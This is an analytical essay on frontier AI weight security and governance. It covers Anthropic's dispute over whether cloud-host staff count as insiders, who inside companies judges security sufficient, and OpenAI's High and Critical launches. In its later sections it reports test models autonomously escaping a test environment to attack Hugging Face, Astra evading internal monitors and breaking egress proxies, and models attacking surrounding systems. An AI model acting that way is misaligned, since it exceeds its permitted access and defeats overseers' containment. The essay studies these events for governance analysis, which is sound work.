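The text of version 2.2 mostly supports Habryka. Anthropic attached the footnote about insiders to the words "internal employees", and justified the exclusion by the "relatively small number of employees" who could steal a model. That reasoning doesn't apply to the staff of a host, which may also be a competitor. The standard's separate requirement for third-party environments also suggests that Anthropic did not regard a host's premises as an extension of its own. However, the definitions refer only to access, not to who employs the person. RAND's study is little help. A participant in the discussion found that it describes insider threats with the phrase "e.g., company employees", which allows for others, but that it discusses almost nobody else.

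Habryka also reported that chatbots, including Anthropic's own, gave answers that supported his view. This is weak evidence, since one of the answers he posted just relied on the same reading of the footnote as his. He was 75% confident that a neutral third party would side with him.

Karnofsky shifted his position under questioning. He said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and that even after asking around he wasn't sure why the footnote refers to systems that process the weights. He then said he thought the standard does cover attacks by a partner's employees who have physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. This puts most data-centre staff back in scope. It also seems to include an executive without authorised access who orders them to steal the weights, which is close to the scenario he had first called out of scope.

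Clearer wording would settle this dispute without revealing anything useful to a thief. Habryka's first choice was an explicit exception for major compute providers. Failing that, he wanted Anthropic to use a word other than "insider" for the people it meant to exclude, or at the very least to define the term clearly. Under version 2.2, if the text was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgment of the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer and aim to clarify the wording in the next update.

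### What the controls can stop

If the standard covers data-centre staff, Anthropic's compliance depends on whether they could take the weights. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic is highly protected against them, but he added that the decision was not his and that he didn't know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls.

Another participant in the discussion defended the cloud companies by citing Amazon's Nitro System, the hardware and software underlying its cloud servers. They said that Nitro gives no Amazon employee, however senior, a way to read customers' data, even during maintenance, and that the security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps. Someone replied that people with physical access have often defeated such protections, and that Anthropic's own paper on the subject implied that current data centres could not yet promise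 security against physical access.

Nitro is designed to stop an individual employee, but Habryka's scenario involves the company itself. A lone technician can't rewrite the system's basic software, but an executive could order the engineers who maintain it to do so. Good evidence that weights are safe from individual employees therefore doesn't prove they are safe from executives, and evidence about Amazon doesn't prove they are safe at Google or Microsoft.

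Confidential computing would address much of the scenario. The weights arrive at the host's server encrypted. Before releasing the decryption key, the developer's system requests a signed statement of the hardware and software the server is running, a step called attestation. If the statement matches an approved configuration, the key goes to a protected area of the chip, the only place the weights are decrypted. Someone who copies the server's ordinary memory can't read the weights, and a host that redirects the job to a tampered-with machine doesn't receive the key.

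The developer then has to trust whoever makes the chip and controls its signing keys. Amazon and Google design some of the AI chips used in their data centres, so a signed statement from one of those chips may be only as reliable as the host. Skilled attackers with physical access to the chip may also get around its protections. RAND places confidential computing at SL4, so a standard that aims near SL3 would not normally require it. This supports Anthropic's view that a hostile cloud provider is a problem for a later level, but Anthropic would then need to remove the hosts' espionage teams from the list of attackers it promises to stop.

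An audit of the partners' sites could produce evidence sooner. Auditors could sample the machines that serve Claude and establish who can log in to them, who can open the racks, who can change the machines' basic software, and whether Anthropic would detect any of this. In a stronger test, a team with a data-centre technician's access would try, with the host's consent, to copy a dummy file the size of the weights. A second trial, in which the host's engineers help the team, would test whether a dishonest executive at the host could steal the weights. Anthropic could publish each trial's result without naming the host.

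### Whether the theft would matter

Habryka himself thought such a theft unlikely. He gave a 50% chance that at least one of Amazon, Google and Microsoft has an espionage team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt on a competitor's weights worth the risk within a year. The 6% covers all competitors, not only Anthropic, and is not the chance that the theft succeeds.

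When the entrepreneur Max Hodak called the idea absurd, Habryka gave a hypothetical calculation for Microsoft. It assumed that 30% of the company's share price depends on having the best AI model, that stealing one makes this 10 percentage points more likely, and that the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected gain is then 3% of the company's value (0.3 × 0.1). A 10% chance of losing 30% would cancel out that gain, so the theft pays only if getting caught would cost less than 30%. Hodak replied that executives would go to prison and the company would suffer permanent damage. Habryka cited Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests despite the risk of huge penalties. The example shows that large companies sometimes commit crimes that look irrational afterwards, but it doesn't show how often.

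These odds affect the risk, but they matter much less to whether Anthropic keeps its promise. Anthropic promised to be highly protected against certain classes of attacker if they try, and it did not limit that promise to attackers who are likely to try.

Karnofsky also thought that the theft would add little danger. At the current level of capability, he worried mainly about individual terrorists and small groups, and he thought developers needed security that "screens off most opportunistic attackers". A cloud company that stole Claude would be very unlikely to use it to make a biological weapon. This argument is persuasive as long as the company keeps the copy to itself. It is weaker for models that speed up AI research, because a competitor has an obvious use for their weights.

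However, Karnofsky's description of the security needed resembles Anthropic's lower standard, ASL-2. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic defined an ASL-2 security system as one that "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers". If that was enough for Opus 4, Anthropic promised more in its ASL-3 list than the threat required. Karnofsky similarly said that so much specific detail in the policy was unlikely to be a good idea.

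Evidence about the model's capabilities would help more than an audit, because no audit can measure how tempted an executive would be to steal it. Anthropic could compare the model with what each host already has, since a company gains little from stealing a model no better than its own. It could also estimate how much the model would speed up that host's research.

### What later versions changed

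Karnofsky said he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise the wording. The next version was 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, and Anthropic had made four smaller updates by July. Version 3.4 does not define "insider", and no changelog entry since May 2025 mentions the question. The policy also no longer includes the ASL-3 list of attackers. Anthropic instead promises to "maintain or improve" its existing ASL-3 protections, so it no longer expressly promises to stop corporate espionage teams, at cloud companies or anywhere else.

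The new text is closer to Karnofsky's view of the threat. For models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers take precautions against "opportunistic theft". Elsewhere in the text, Anthropic refers to "employees and other insiders", including a company's chief executive, and counts AI systems as possible insiders. Some insiders are evidently not employees, but it is unclear from the text whether a technician at Amazon would be one of them.

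For models that automate research, Anthropic also recommends that companies not have to treat one another as threats to their weights if they are bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. If such a regime existed, it would provide a separate basis for not counting Google and Microsoft as threats.

Anthropic now reports on its safeguards in Risk Reports, and the February 2026 report has an appendix on model weight security. Version 3.4 requires these reports to discuss how effective the security measures are. Anthropic could use them to publish how many people can access the weights, how many of those people work for its hosts, and how it checks the hosts' sites.

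## Who inside a company decides that security is good enough?

Whether weight security is good enough looks like a question for security engineers, but they can answer only part of it. The judgment combines four questions:

1. Which attackers would become more dangerous if they had this model's weights?
2. Would the company's controls stop those attackers?
3. Is the remaining risk acceptable?
4. Should the company go ahead with training, using or releasing the model?

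The risk unit can best judge who would become more dangerous with the model's weights, because it tests the model and studies what a terrorist group or a state weapons programme lacks. Security engineers know most about whether the controls would stop a given attacker. A responsible officer or a committee should combine these two findings to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The decision to launch also depends on revenue, competitors and the good the model might do, so it belongs to top management.

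The companies' published rules are fairly clear about who accepts the risk and approves a launch, but much vaguer about who answers the two factual questions.

Holden Karnofsky led work on the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In the dispute over cloud providers, he wrote that he believed Anthropic met its ASL-3 Security Standard, but added, "This isn't my call". He had been readier to say which attackers the policy covered, while Clinton, from the security team, had vouched for the controls. The remark is direct evidence that someone who knew the policy very well still regarded the verdict on security as another person's responsibility, though it doesn't show whose.

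### An invented example

Suppose a company is about to launch a model that could help people make biological weapons. Its engineers estimate the chance that each group of attackers will steal the weights in a given year, and its risk unit estimates the chance that a theft by that group would lead to a catastrophe. The figures in this example are invented.

| Attacker | Yearly chance of theft (engineers) | Chance of catastrophic use afterwards (risk unit) | Yearly risk |
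|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| States | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The yearly risk is the product of the two estimates. States are ten times as likely to get the weights but a tenth as likely to cause a catastrophe with them, so each group contributes one chance in 10,000.

Suppose the company's security standard leaves states out, as Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does for states that specifically target the company. The engineers' own figure shows that states are more likely than criminals to succeed if they try to steal the weights. The case for leaving states out then rests on the risk unit's estimate that a state has only a 0.1% chance of trying, which the engineers can't check. If the true chance were 1%, the same as for criminals, states would add 0.1% a year to the risk of theft, and the standard would address only one eleventh of the total risk.

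Even with the original figures, criminals and states contribute equally to the total risk, so the figures don't favor starting with either group. Cutting the criminals' chance of theft from 1% to 0.1% would lower the total risk from 0.02% to 0.011%, and cutting the states' chance from 10% to 1% would lower it by the same amount. The better argument for starting with criminals is that stopping them probably costs far less. That is a reason to accept the risk from states for now, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

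The risk unit also has to consider what happens to a stolen copy. Suppose one state theft in ten ends with the weights leaking to criminals, who then have their usual 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. This adds 10% × 10% × 1%, or 0.01% a year, doubling the risk from states. A network engineer has no special insight into whether a government would keep its copy secret, because that depends on politics and intelligence.

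The two teams can't work entirely separately, either. Attackers try harder to steal a more useful model, so the engineers need to know who would want the weights before they can estimate the chance of theft. An estimate made for last year's model may be too low for this year's, even if the defences haven't changed.

Anthropic used similar reasoning, without numbers, when it left the most capable attackers out of the ASL-3 standard because it expected the model to add little to their ability to do harm. A finding about the model's capabilities therefore determined which attackers the security team had to stop.

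In the example, the total risk is one chance in 5,000 a year. Neither team can use its expertise to establish whether that is acceptable. If five companies each ran the same risk, the total would be about one in 1,000 a year, so the answer may also depend on whether the person judging looks at one company or the whole industry.

### Anthropic

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer used a Safeguards Report to decide whether the company had met the standard. Anthropic did not specify which team would write the report. The same two people also decided any questions about deployment, including whether to launch.

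Anthropic's two decision-makers had to share their decision, the report and any feedback on the report with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The policy did not require either body to approve the decision, and it allowed most of the feedback to come too late to affect it. Comments from inside and outside experts were generally meant to improve future assessments, although Anthropic said the two decision-makers would "likely" seek them beforehand on high-stakes issues.

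Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Under version 2.2, the officer's duties included approving training and deployment decisions, making sure the work had enough resources, and receiving reports that the company had broken its rules. The officer also reviewed major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy, and so was probably the right person to ask whether a new cloud host met the security standard. The officer also interpreted the policy, so the person who helped decide whether Anthropic was "highly protected" could also decide what the phrase meant.

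When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, the officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, according to *The end of voluntary pauses*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer. A chief scientist is well qualified to weigh evidence about a model's abilities. But both he and the chief executive, the two people who made the decision, had a large stake in building and releasing models.

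The board had more formal power over the list of attackers than over the decision on whether the controls were good enough. The list was part of the policy, and Anthropic required the board to approve any change to the policy, in consultation with the Trust. The board therefore had to approve an amendment to the rule on insiders, but not a finding that the controls met the amended rule.

The Trust's influence on a launch is mostly indirect. An overview of the company's voluntary commitments (Anthropic, 2026) describes the Trust as an independent body of trustees who have no financial interest in the company and have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. They can elect board members and, over time, appoint a majority of the board. This gives directors a reason to take the Trust's concerns seriously, but replacing directors is a slow way to correct a mistaken security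 judgment about a model that is ready to launch.

Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, no longer has a separate Safeguards Report. Weight security is now one subject of the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The required contents match the four questions well. The report must specify the threats, describe the safeguards and their effectiveness, assess the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. In-house subject experts make the assessments and draft the report, and Anthropic collects comments from other staff and usually from trusted outsiders.

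The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision, which now covers the adequacy of the whole risk assessment and any plans that depend on it. They share their decision with the board and the Trust "promptly" after approving the report, whereas version 2.2 required them to share it before going ahead.

The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve going ahead when the case for it depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models. For example, Anthropic might argue that theft of its weights would matter little because a rival's equally capable model was easier to steal. The extra approval is a sensible check, because a company under competitive pressure would find this argument attractive. But someone first has to decide that the argument plays a "major role" in the case. The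 policy doesn't assign that decision, so it presumably falls to the same two executives.

Risk Reports are not tied to particular launches. When Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, and the officer still approves relevant deployment decisions. But version 3.4 doesn't require a separate verdict that weight security is sufficient for the new model, whereas version 2.2 required two named office-holders to reach one at an identifiable point. The verdict may now be only implied by a broader decision.

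Anthropic has also narrowed access to its unredacted Risk Report. Earlier versions of the rewritten policy gave it to all staff with regular clearance. Since July 2026, the company has promised it to at least 200 employees, while the rest receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share widely. Details of unfixed security weaknesses would fit that description. Restricting them helps protect against insiders, but it also means fewer people can notice when a report is too optimistic.

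Anthropic's plans of October 2024 included an Executive Risk Council, which would have periodically reviewed whether the security programmes met the company's internal policies, its contracts and the law. The council might have examined the controls before the verdict reached top management, and it could have questioned the engineers in much more detail than a chief executive reading a report. It has no role in version 2.2 or version 3.4, though Anthropic may have set it up without announcing it.

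### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, staff prepare a Safeguards Report for a model that needs protection. For each way the model could lead to severe harm, the report identifies the security controls and other safeguards meant to prevent it. The report also assesses the remaining risk. It goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior safety staff from across the company, which can recommend going ahead, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or call for stronger ones.

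OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. In 2024 OpenAI said that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. A board that can reverse a decision is in a stronger position than one the company only has to inform, though much depends on whether the directors learn about a weakness in time.

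OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes a written recommendation, and a chief executive who disagreed would have to overrule it. But the group is inside the company, and its members answer to the leadership it advises. It also considers misuse of the product together with theft of the weights. The framework does not ask the security engineering team for a separate verdict on theft, so a reader can't tell how much the engineers' view influences the group.

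Version 2 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, listed three councils as examples of the company's review bodies: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust and Compliance Council. The appropriate bodies would review and approve a response plan when a model reached an alert threshold, an early warning that it was nearing a dangerous capability. Before a general release, a governance body also had to find the safety case, a structured argument that the risk was acceptable, to be adequate.

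Google did not specify which decisions each council would make. It put the safety case under its deployment rules and listed the recommended security levels separately. Judging from the framework's structure, one of the councils would probably consider weight security as part of the response plan.

The table separates what the companies have published from what their rules only suggest.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
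|---|---|---|---|
| Who would become more dangerous? | Published: a list in the policy, with board approval (2.2); in-house experts (3.4). Inferred: the risk unit supplies the evidence | Published: the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence. Inferred: the risk unit supplies it | Published: capability thresholds in the framework. Inferred: the risk unit applies them |
| Would the controls stop them? | Published: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Inferred: security engineers supply the evidence | Published: the Safety Advisory Group reviews a report. Inferred: security engineers supply the evidence | Inferred: security engineers judge, and a council reviews |
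| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Published: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Published: the Safety Advisory Group advises, leadership accepts | Published: a governance body, for the safety case |
| Should the company go ahead? | Published: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Published: leadership, subject to reversal by the board | Inferred: senior management, once a governance body approves |

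The security engineering team's role can only be inferred. The team almost certainly supplies the evidence about controls, since nobody else could, but none of the three companies has published a rule requiring the head of security to state whether the controls are sufficient.

### How the US government divides the decision

US federal agencies have long faced a similar problem with their own computer systems. They follow the Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, which published the current version in 2018. The process starts from the harm a breach would cause. That determines how much protection the system needs, and the agency then selects controls to match and installs them. Afterwards the framework divides responsibility among three roles:

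- The system owner is responsible for building and running the system, including its security controls.
- The control assessor tests whether the controls work and writes a report on what is missing or defective.
- The authorising official, a senior manager, reads the report and decides whether the agency will accept the risk.

The authorising official can't also be the system's owner. For systems where a breach could do serious damage, NIST's control catalogue calls for assessors who are independent of the people who built and run the controls. The official receives the security plan, the assessor's report and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them, and can then refuse or authorise the system, possibly with conditions and an expiry date. Staff can help prepare the decision, but the official personally accepts the risk.

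Suppose a developer followed this procedure. Two weeks before a launch, hired testers use a contractor's account to reach a server that holds the weights. The engineers close the route in three days, but the testers need another month to check that no similar route remains. A summary for the chief executive could truthfully call the flaw fixed, but an assessor would have to report that it was fixed and not yet retested. The chief executive could still approve the launch on time, but would be accepting a specific, recorded risk.

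In these terms, a developer's security engineering team acts as system owner, and top management acts as authorising official. The assessor is the hardest role to identify. Anthropic expected its audits under version 2.2 to include independent testing, but it didn't require a tester's findings to go to the two decision-makers with the Safeguards Report. The company may have included them anyway.

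The pressure to launch remains under the federal model. An authorising official usually wants the agency's system to start working, just as a chief executive wants the product to ship. Agencies can also turn the procedure into paperwork, with assessors checking that a document describes a control instead of trying to defeat the control. The model's main advantage is that whoever accepts the risk must first receive someone else's account of the weaknesses.

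### Should the security team have the last word?

The best argument for leaving the verdict to security staff is that they know the most. They know which alarms produce so many false warnings that people ignore them, which colleagues approve access requests without reading them, and how close the last group of testers came to reaching the weights. Much of this gets lost in a report, where "two people must approve every access request" may be true of either a careful process or a careless one.

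Security staff also have weaknesses as judges. They would be evaluating their own work, and an engineer who overlooked a route of attack when designing the defences may overlook it again when checking them. They report to executives who want to launch, so they may feel pressure to approve. They may also be too cautious, because a company is more likely to blame its security team for a theft than for an unnecessary delay. As the invented example showed, the engineers can't tell how much harm a theft would do, so they can't judge how much protection is enough.

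A separate judge can correct for some of this, but only if that person is also independent of the launch. Anthropic has given a reason to doubt that its own assessments were fully independent. GovAI reports that Anthropic justified its 2026 policy rewrite partly by the old policy's perverse incentives. The company had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. According to Transformer, Karnofsky said the old commitments created pressure to underplay models' abilities in internal risk assessments.

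Both accounts concern findings about capabilities, which the risk unit supplies. But a company can avoid an expensive delay by finding either that the model isn't dangerous enough to need stronger security or that its existing security is strong enough. It has the same incentive to reach either finding, and outsiders can check the security finding less easily, because they can test a released model but not the company's network. Anthropic acknowledges in version 3.4 that work on safeguards, including security, can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

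One response to this pressure is to remove the penalty for an honest finding, as Anthropic did in part. Another is to protect the people who make the finding. The head of security could write a signed statement of which attackers the controls should stop, which weaknesses remain open and how long it would take to fix them. Testers who did not build the controls would check the statement. Executives could launch despite an unfavourable statement, but they couldn't edit it, and the board would receive it with their reasons for launching. The people who understand the controls would then judge them, but engineers wouldn't have to decide how much risk society should bear.

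Anthropic already has part of this arrangement. Under both versions of its policy, the board and the Trust receive internal feedback along with the report, so a security engineer's written objection could reach the directors. But the engineer would have to volunteer it, perhaps days before a launch that most of their colleagues want. If a statement were required, the engineer wouldn't have to decide whether to speak up.

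RAND's benchmark for SL4 gives the security team authority to refuse when other departments want to compromise on security. This works well for shortcuts such as a researcher's request to copy the weights to a less secure cluster, because the security team understands both the request and its danger. A veto over the launch is harder to justify, because withholding a model may also do harm, for example if hospitals or network defenders would have used it. A security chief has no special ability to weigh that harm against the risk of theft.

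Staff who believe the company has approved inadequate security also need someone to report it to. Under version 2.2, employees could report possible violations anonymously, but the reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had helped make the decision. Reports went directly to the board only if they concerned the officer's own conduct. Under version 3.4, employees can choose a recipient, and the options include at least one executive who does not report to the officer. Anthropic also updates the board every quarter on all reports, substantiated or not.

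## What have OpenAI and Google shown when models crossed thresholds?

OpenAI has three times launched a model at a capability level that none of its earlier models had reached. ChatGPT agent, in July 2025, was the first it treated as High in biology, and GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026, was the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra became its first model at the Critical level in September 2026. OpenAI's framework requires security controls at both levels, so each launch depended partly on a judgment that the weights were well enough protected. OpenAI published a system card for each model, which reports its abilities, tests and safeguards. The cards contain detailed evidence about misuse of the product but very little about theft of the weights.

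### Two launches at the High level

ChatGPT agent can browse the web and run code to complete tasks for its user. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It applied the High safeguards as a precaution, much as Anthropic had done for Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

OpenAI made three claims for those safeguards. The first was that users could not cause severe harm by the routes it had studied. The second was that if harmful help did get past the defences, OpenAI would detect the misuse and respond in time. The third was that additional security controls would "further minimize" the risk that someone steals a helpful-only version of the model, one without trained refusals. Only the third claim concerns theft, and it leaves out theft of the ordinary version. As the fine-tuning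 experiments on Llama showed, a thief who takes that version may be able to remove its refusals cheaply, so the ordinary weights need almost as much protection.

A separate paragraph on security does cover the ordinary weights. OpenAI listed access control, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data, monitoring, and tools for detecting weight theft. It also has teams that respond to intrusions, study likely attackers, and look for dishonest insiders. These are the right kinds of control, but OpenAI did not specify there which attackers the controls should stop, how it had tested them, or whether they met its own High standard.

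Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI explained why it considered the remaining risk acceptable, without discussing theft of the weights. It argued mainly that universal jailbreaks are hard to find and that it could respond quickly to any that became public. As evidence, it reported that sixteen specialists with relevant doctorates attacked the safeguards and that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, found seven universal attacks, which OpenAI said it had patched. This evidence is specific enough for an outsider to dispute the conclusion, for example by arguing that seven is too many.

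OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) covers a model that writes and tests software. OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the High level for cyberattacks. OpenAI reused the paragraph from 2025 almost word for word to describe its security controls, so the text still refers to the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent".

The reuse may be harmless, because OpenAI applies one High standard to every capability it tracks and the same controls may have protected both models. But the two models would attract different thieves. A criminal gang with no use for a biology assistant could make money from a model that automates hacking. The reused paragraph doesn't show whether OpenAI had reconsidered who might try to steal the model.

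The Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's internal review committee, found that the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex sufficiently minimised the cyber risk. The four main safeguards OpenAI listed for the launch were refusal training, monitoring of conversations, action against suspicious accounts, and identity checks for advanced use. None of these protects the weights, and the six remaining risks OpenAI listed did not include theft. Yet the company did publish unfavourable results about misuse. Its testers found six complete universal jailbreaks against one monitoring component, and UK AISI developed another universal jailbreak in about ten hours.

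The committee read an internal Safeguards Report that contained more than the public summary, so its members may have considered theft in detail. The published text shows that OpenAI had controls against theft, but gives no reasons for finding them sufficient.

### A break-in by the company's own agents

Protecting weights from theft means keeping people from copying them. A developer also has to keep the running model within its assigned systems and permissions, which is often called containment. (Anthropic's first policy used that word more broadly, to include preventing theft.) Either protection can fail without the other, but both would fail if a model copied its own weights to an outside server.

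When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, it discussed the risk that a model with strong hacking skills might copy itself out of the company or sabotage the company's research. The model would have to be inclined to do this and able to work alone for long periods, and OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex met either condition. But it acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use was not good enough to support a Safeguards Report on this danger.

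OpenAI then explained why the framework did not require one. The text could be read as requiring safeguards for internal use of any model at the High cyber level. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant only models that also had long-range autonomy. But it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitutes to decide whether the rule applied.

Five months later, containment failed when models that OpenAI was testing autonomously planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*. The test measured their ability to exploit software flaws. Axios reported that the breach involved an unreleased model other than Astra.

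OpenAI's posts describe an attack by its agents on another company, not a theft of its own weights. The incident showed that a model could escape a test environment and break into a real organisation, but it is much weaker evidence about whether weights could be stolen. A thief inside the same research cluster might have found a similar way out, but a limit on outgoing traffic could stop them from copying the weights out and still let a cyberattack through.

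OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, it had guarded those products better than its research environment, where the newest models run.

Some of the controls that OpenAI has since tightened address both problems, but others help mainly with one.

| Control | Against theft of the weights | Against a model exceeding its limits |
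|---|---|---|
| Encrypting saved copies | Makes a stolen file useless without the key | Little help once the model is running |
| Restricting access rights | Leaves fewer people and accounts able to take a copy | Limits what the model can do with credentials it finds |
| Isolating test environments | Helps if the thief starts inside one | The main barrier |
| Restricting network connections | Slows or blocks the transfer | Keeps the model off the internet |
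| Monitoring the model's reasoning and actions | Helps mainly if the model itself is the thief | Can reveal and interrupt misbehaviour |

### The pause in August

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which workloads could resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for release.

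On 6 August, OpenAI concluded from new tests of Astra that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The assessment was preliminary, and OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI still tightened its security immediately.

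OpenAI's strengthened requirements included better protection and encryption of the weights to make theft harder. To contain the model, they also included isolated test environments, sandboxes (sealed-off spaces for running code) and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. Restrictions on network access served both purposes. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the requirements.

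Eleven days later, OpenAI published much more detail, nearly all of it about containment. It described security measures as limits on what AI systems "can access or affect". Compromising a single program should no longer be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. If monitoring showed a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. A significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold.

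An auditor could check most of these requirements. OpenAI offered nothing comparable about the weights. It did not specify which copies the new encryption covered or who held the keys. It had already described encrypting unreleased weights in May, so the August measure presumably extended that encryption, but OpenAI did not explain what had changed.

OpenAI was also already testing Astra when it announced the stricter controls, so earlier copies of the weights had spent some time under weaker controls.

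OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, when it restarted the run under the new safety and security requirements. Some smaller experimental runs remained paused. OpenAI did not say in its August and September posts who judged that a workload met the requirements or who approved the restart. The engineers who ran the systems may have checked their own work, or a separate team may have checked it.

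### The finding that Astra was safe to release

In a post on 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It said the safeguards had to cover two routes to harm: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions. It did not list theft as a route or mention the weights.

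That is a serious omission, because Astra would be valuable to a thief. OpenAI's experts had the model try to attack a widely used web browser, giving it only the goal and some standard tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours, though on a version that lacked some protections, and took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In tests by the outside security firm Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target.

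OpenAI's results give a rough idea of how much the safeguards block. Under the default safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that a flaw can be used. Under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. Removing all the safeguards might make a larger difference, because Daybreak Blue keeps some restrictions. A thief could escape most of the safeguards, so much of their effect depends on nobody else having a copy of the model.

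The system card, published with the release on 3 September, does cover the weights. OpenAI reported that it had encrypted Astra's checkpoints (the copies saved during training) and tightened access to them. The card's section on security controls otherwise repeats most of the 2025 list and adds stronger isolation of networks and sandboxes. OpenAI again did not specify a class of attacker or a security level.

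In the same card, OpenAI's analysis of biological misuse distinguished between lone attackers, non-state groups, state programmes and insiders. OpenAI did not do the same for theft of model weights, so readers can't tell whether the controls are supposed to stop a criminal gang or an intelligence service.

The Safety Advisory Group recommended the launch safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership judged them sufficient. OpenAI described its security controls in the chapter on safeguards, so the decision appears to include them. But its threat model for cyberattacks again covered malicious users and the model's own actions. Readers can follow OpenAI's argument that the safeguards are sufficient against those two threats, but they have to trust its judgment about weight theft.

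OpenAI provided better evidence about containment, some of it unfavourable. It tested whether Astra could break 22 pieces of software inspired by those in its internal systems. Astra broke ten, including one of three egress proxies, which are programs that control outgoing traffic. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had broken one of the 22. The proxy result matters for theft too, because a thief may have to get the weights past the same kind of program to reach the internet. OpenAI said its security does not depend on these components because other layers surround them. That is plausible, but OpenAI gave no similar result for the layers together.

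Astra could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Without such instructions, it behaved better than its predecessor. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very difficult tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. These tests measure whether a model attacks unprompted, which matters less if someone else is controlling the model or if it recognises the test.

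OpenAI released the model in stages. It first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to more defenders through Daybreak Blue. A staged release limits misuse but does little to prevent theft, because the servers need the complete weights no matter who uses the model. However, a smaller launch may need fewer servers.

### Google's recommended levels

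Unlike OpenAI's cards, Google DeepMind's framework includes a security level that an outsider can look up. For a model as good at finding unknown flaws as Astra, the recommended level would presumably be about SL2, which does not cover insiders or organised crime.

Google's framework recommends a security level, which doesn't by itself establish how well Google protects Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 4 Argon. A recommendation that models of a certain kind should have SL2 protection still holds however badly a company guards its servers. An auditor could test the claim that a particular model's weights have SL2 protection, because that claim could turn out to be false.

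Google would have to make that claim about the individual model. The recommended security level applies only once a model reaches the capability threshold, so if Google finds that a model has not reached it, the company can follow its framework without showing that the weights have SL2 protection. For a model that Google finds has reached the threshold, a useful report would give the security level achieved, any missing measures and the method of checking.

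### Lists, findings, tests and delays

OpenAI's three launches produced different kinds of evidence, which deserve different weight.

| Model | Controls on the weights | Finding of sufficiency | Outside tests | Delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | One general paragraph | Argued for misuse | Jailbreaks | None described with the security controls |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | The same paragraph, almost unchanged | Safety Advisory Group; argued for misuse | Jailbreaks and hacking ability | Full developer access |
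| GPT-6 Astra | A similar list, plus encrypted checkpoints and tighter access | Leadership, on the group's recommendation; argued for misuse and unauthorised actions | Jailbreaks, hacking ability and biology | Internal work, training runs and parts of the release |

A list of controls is the weakest evidence of these, because a company could truthfully publish the same list whether the controls worked well or badly. The finding that safeguards were sufficient is stronger, because identifiable people made it with more information than the public had. Its value still depends on what they considered, and OpenAI's published reasoning leaves out theft of the weights.

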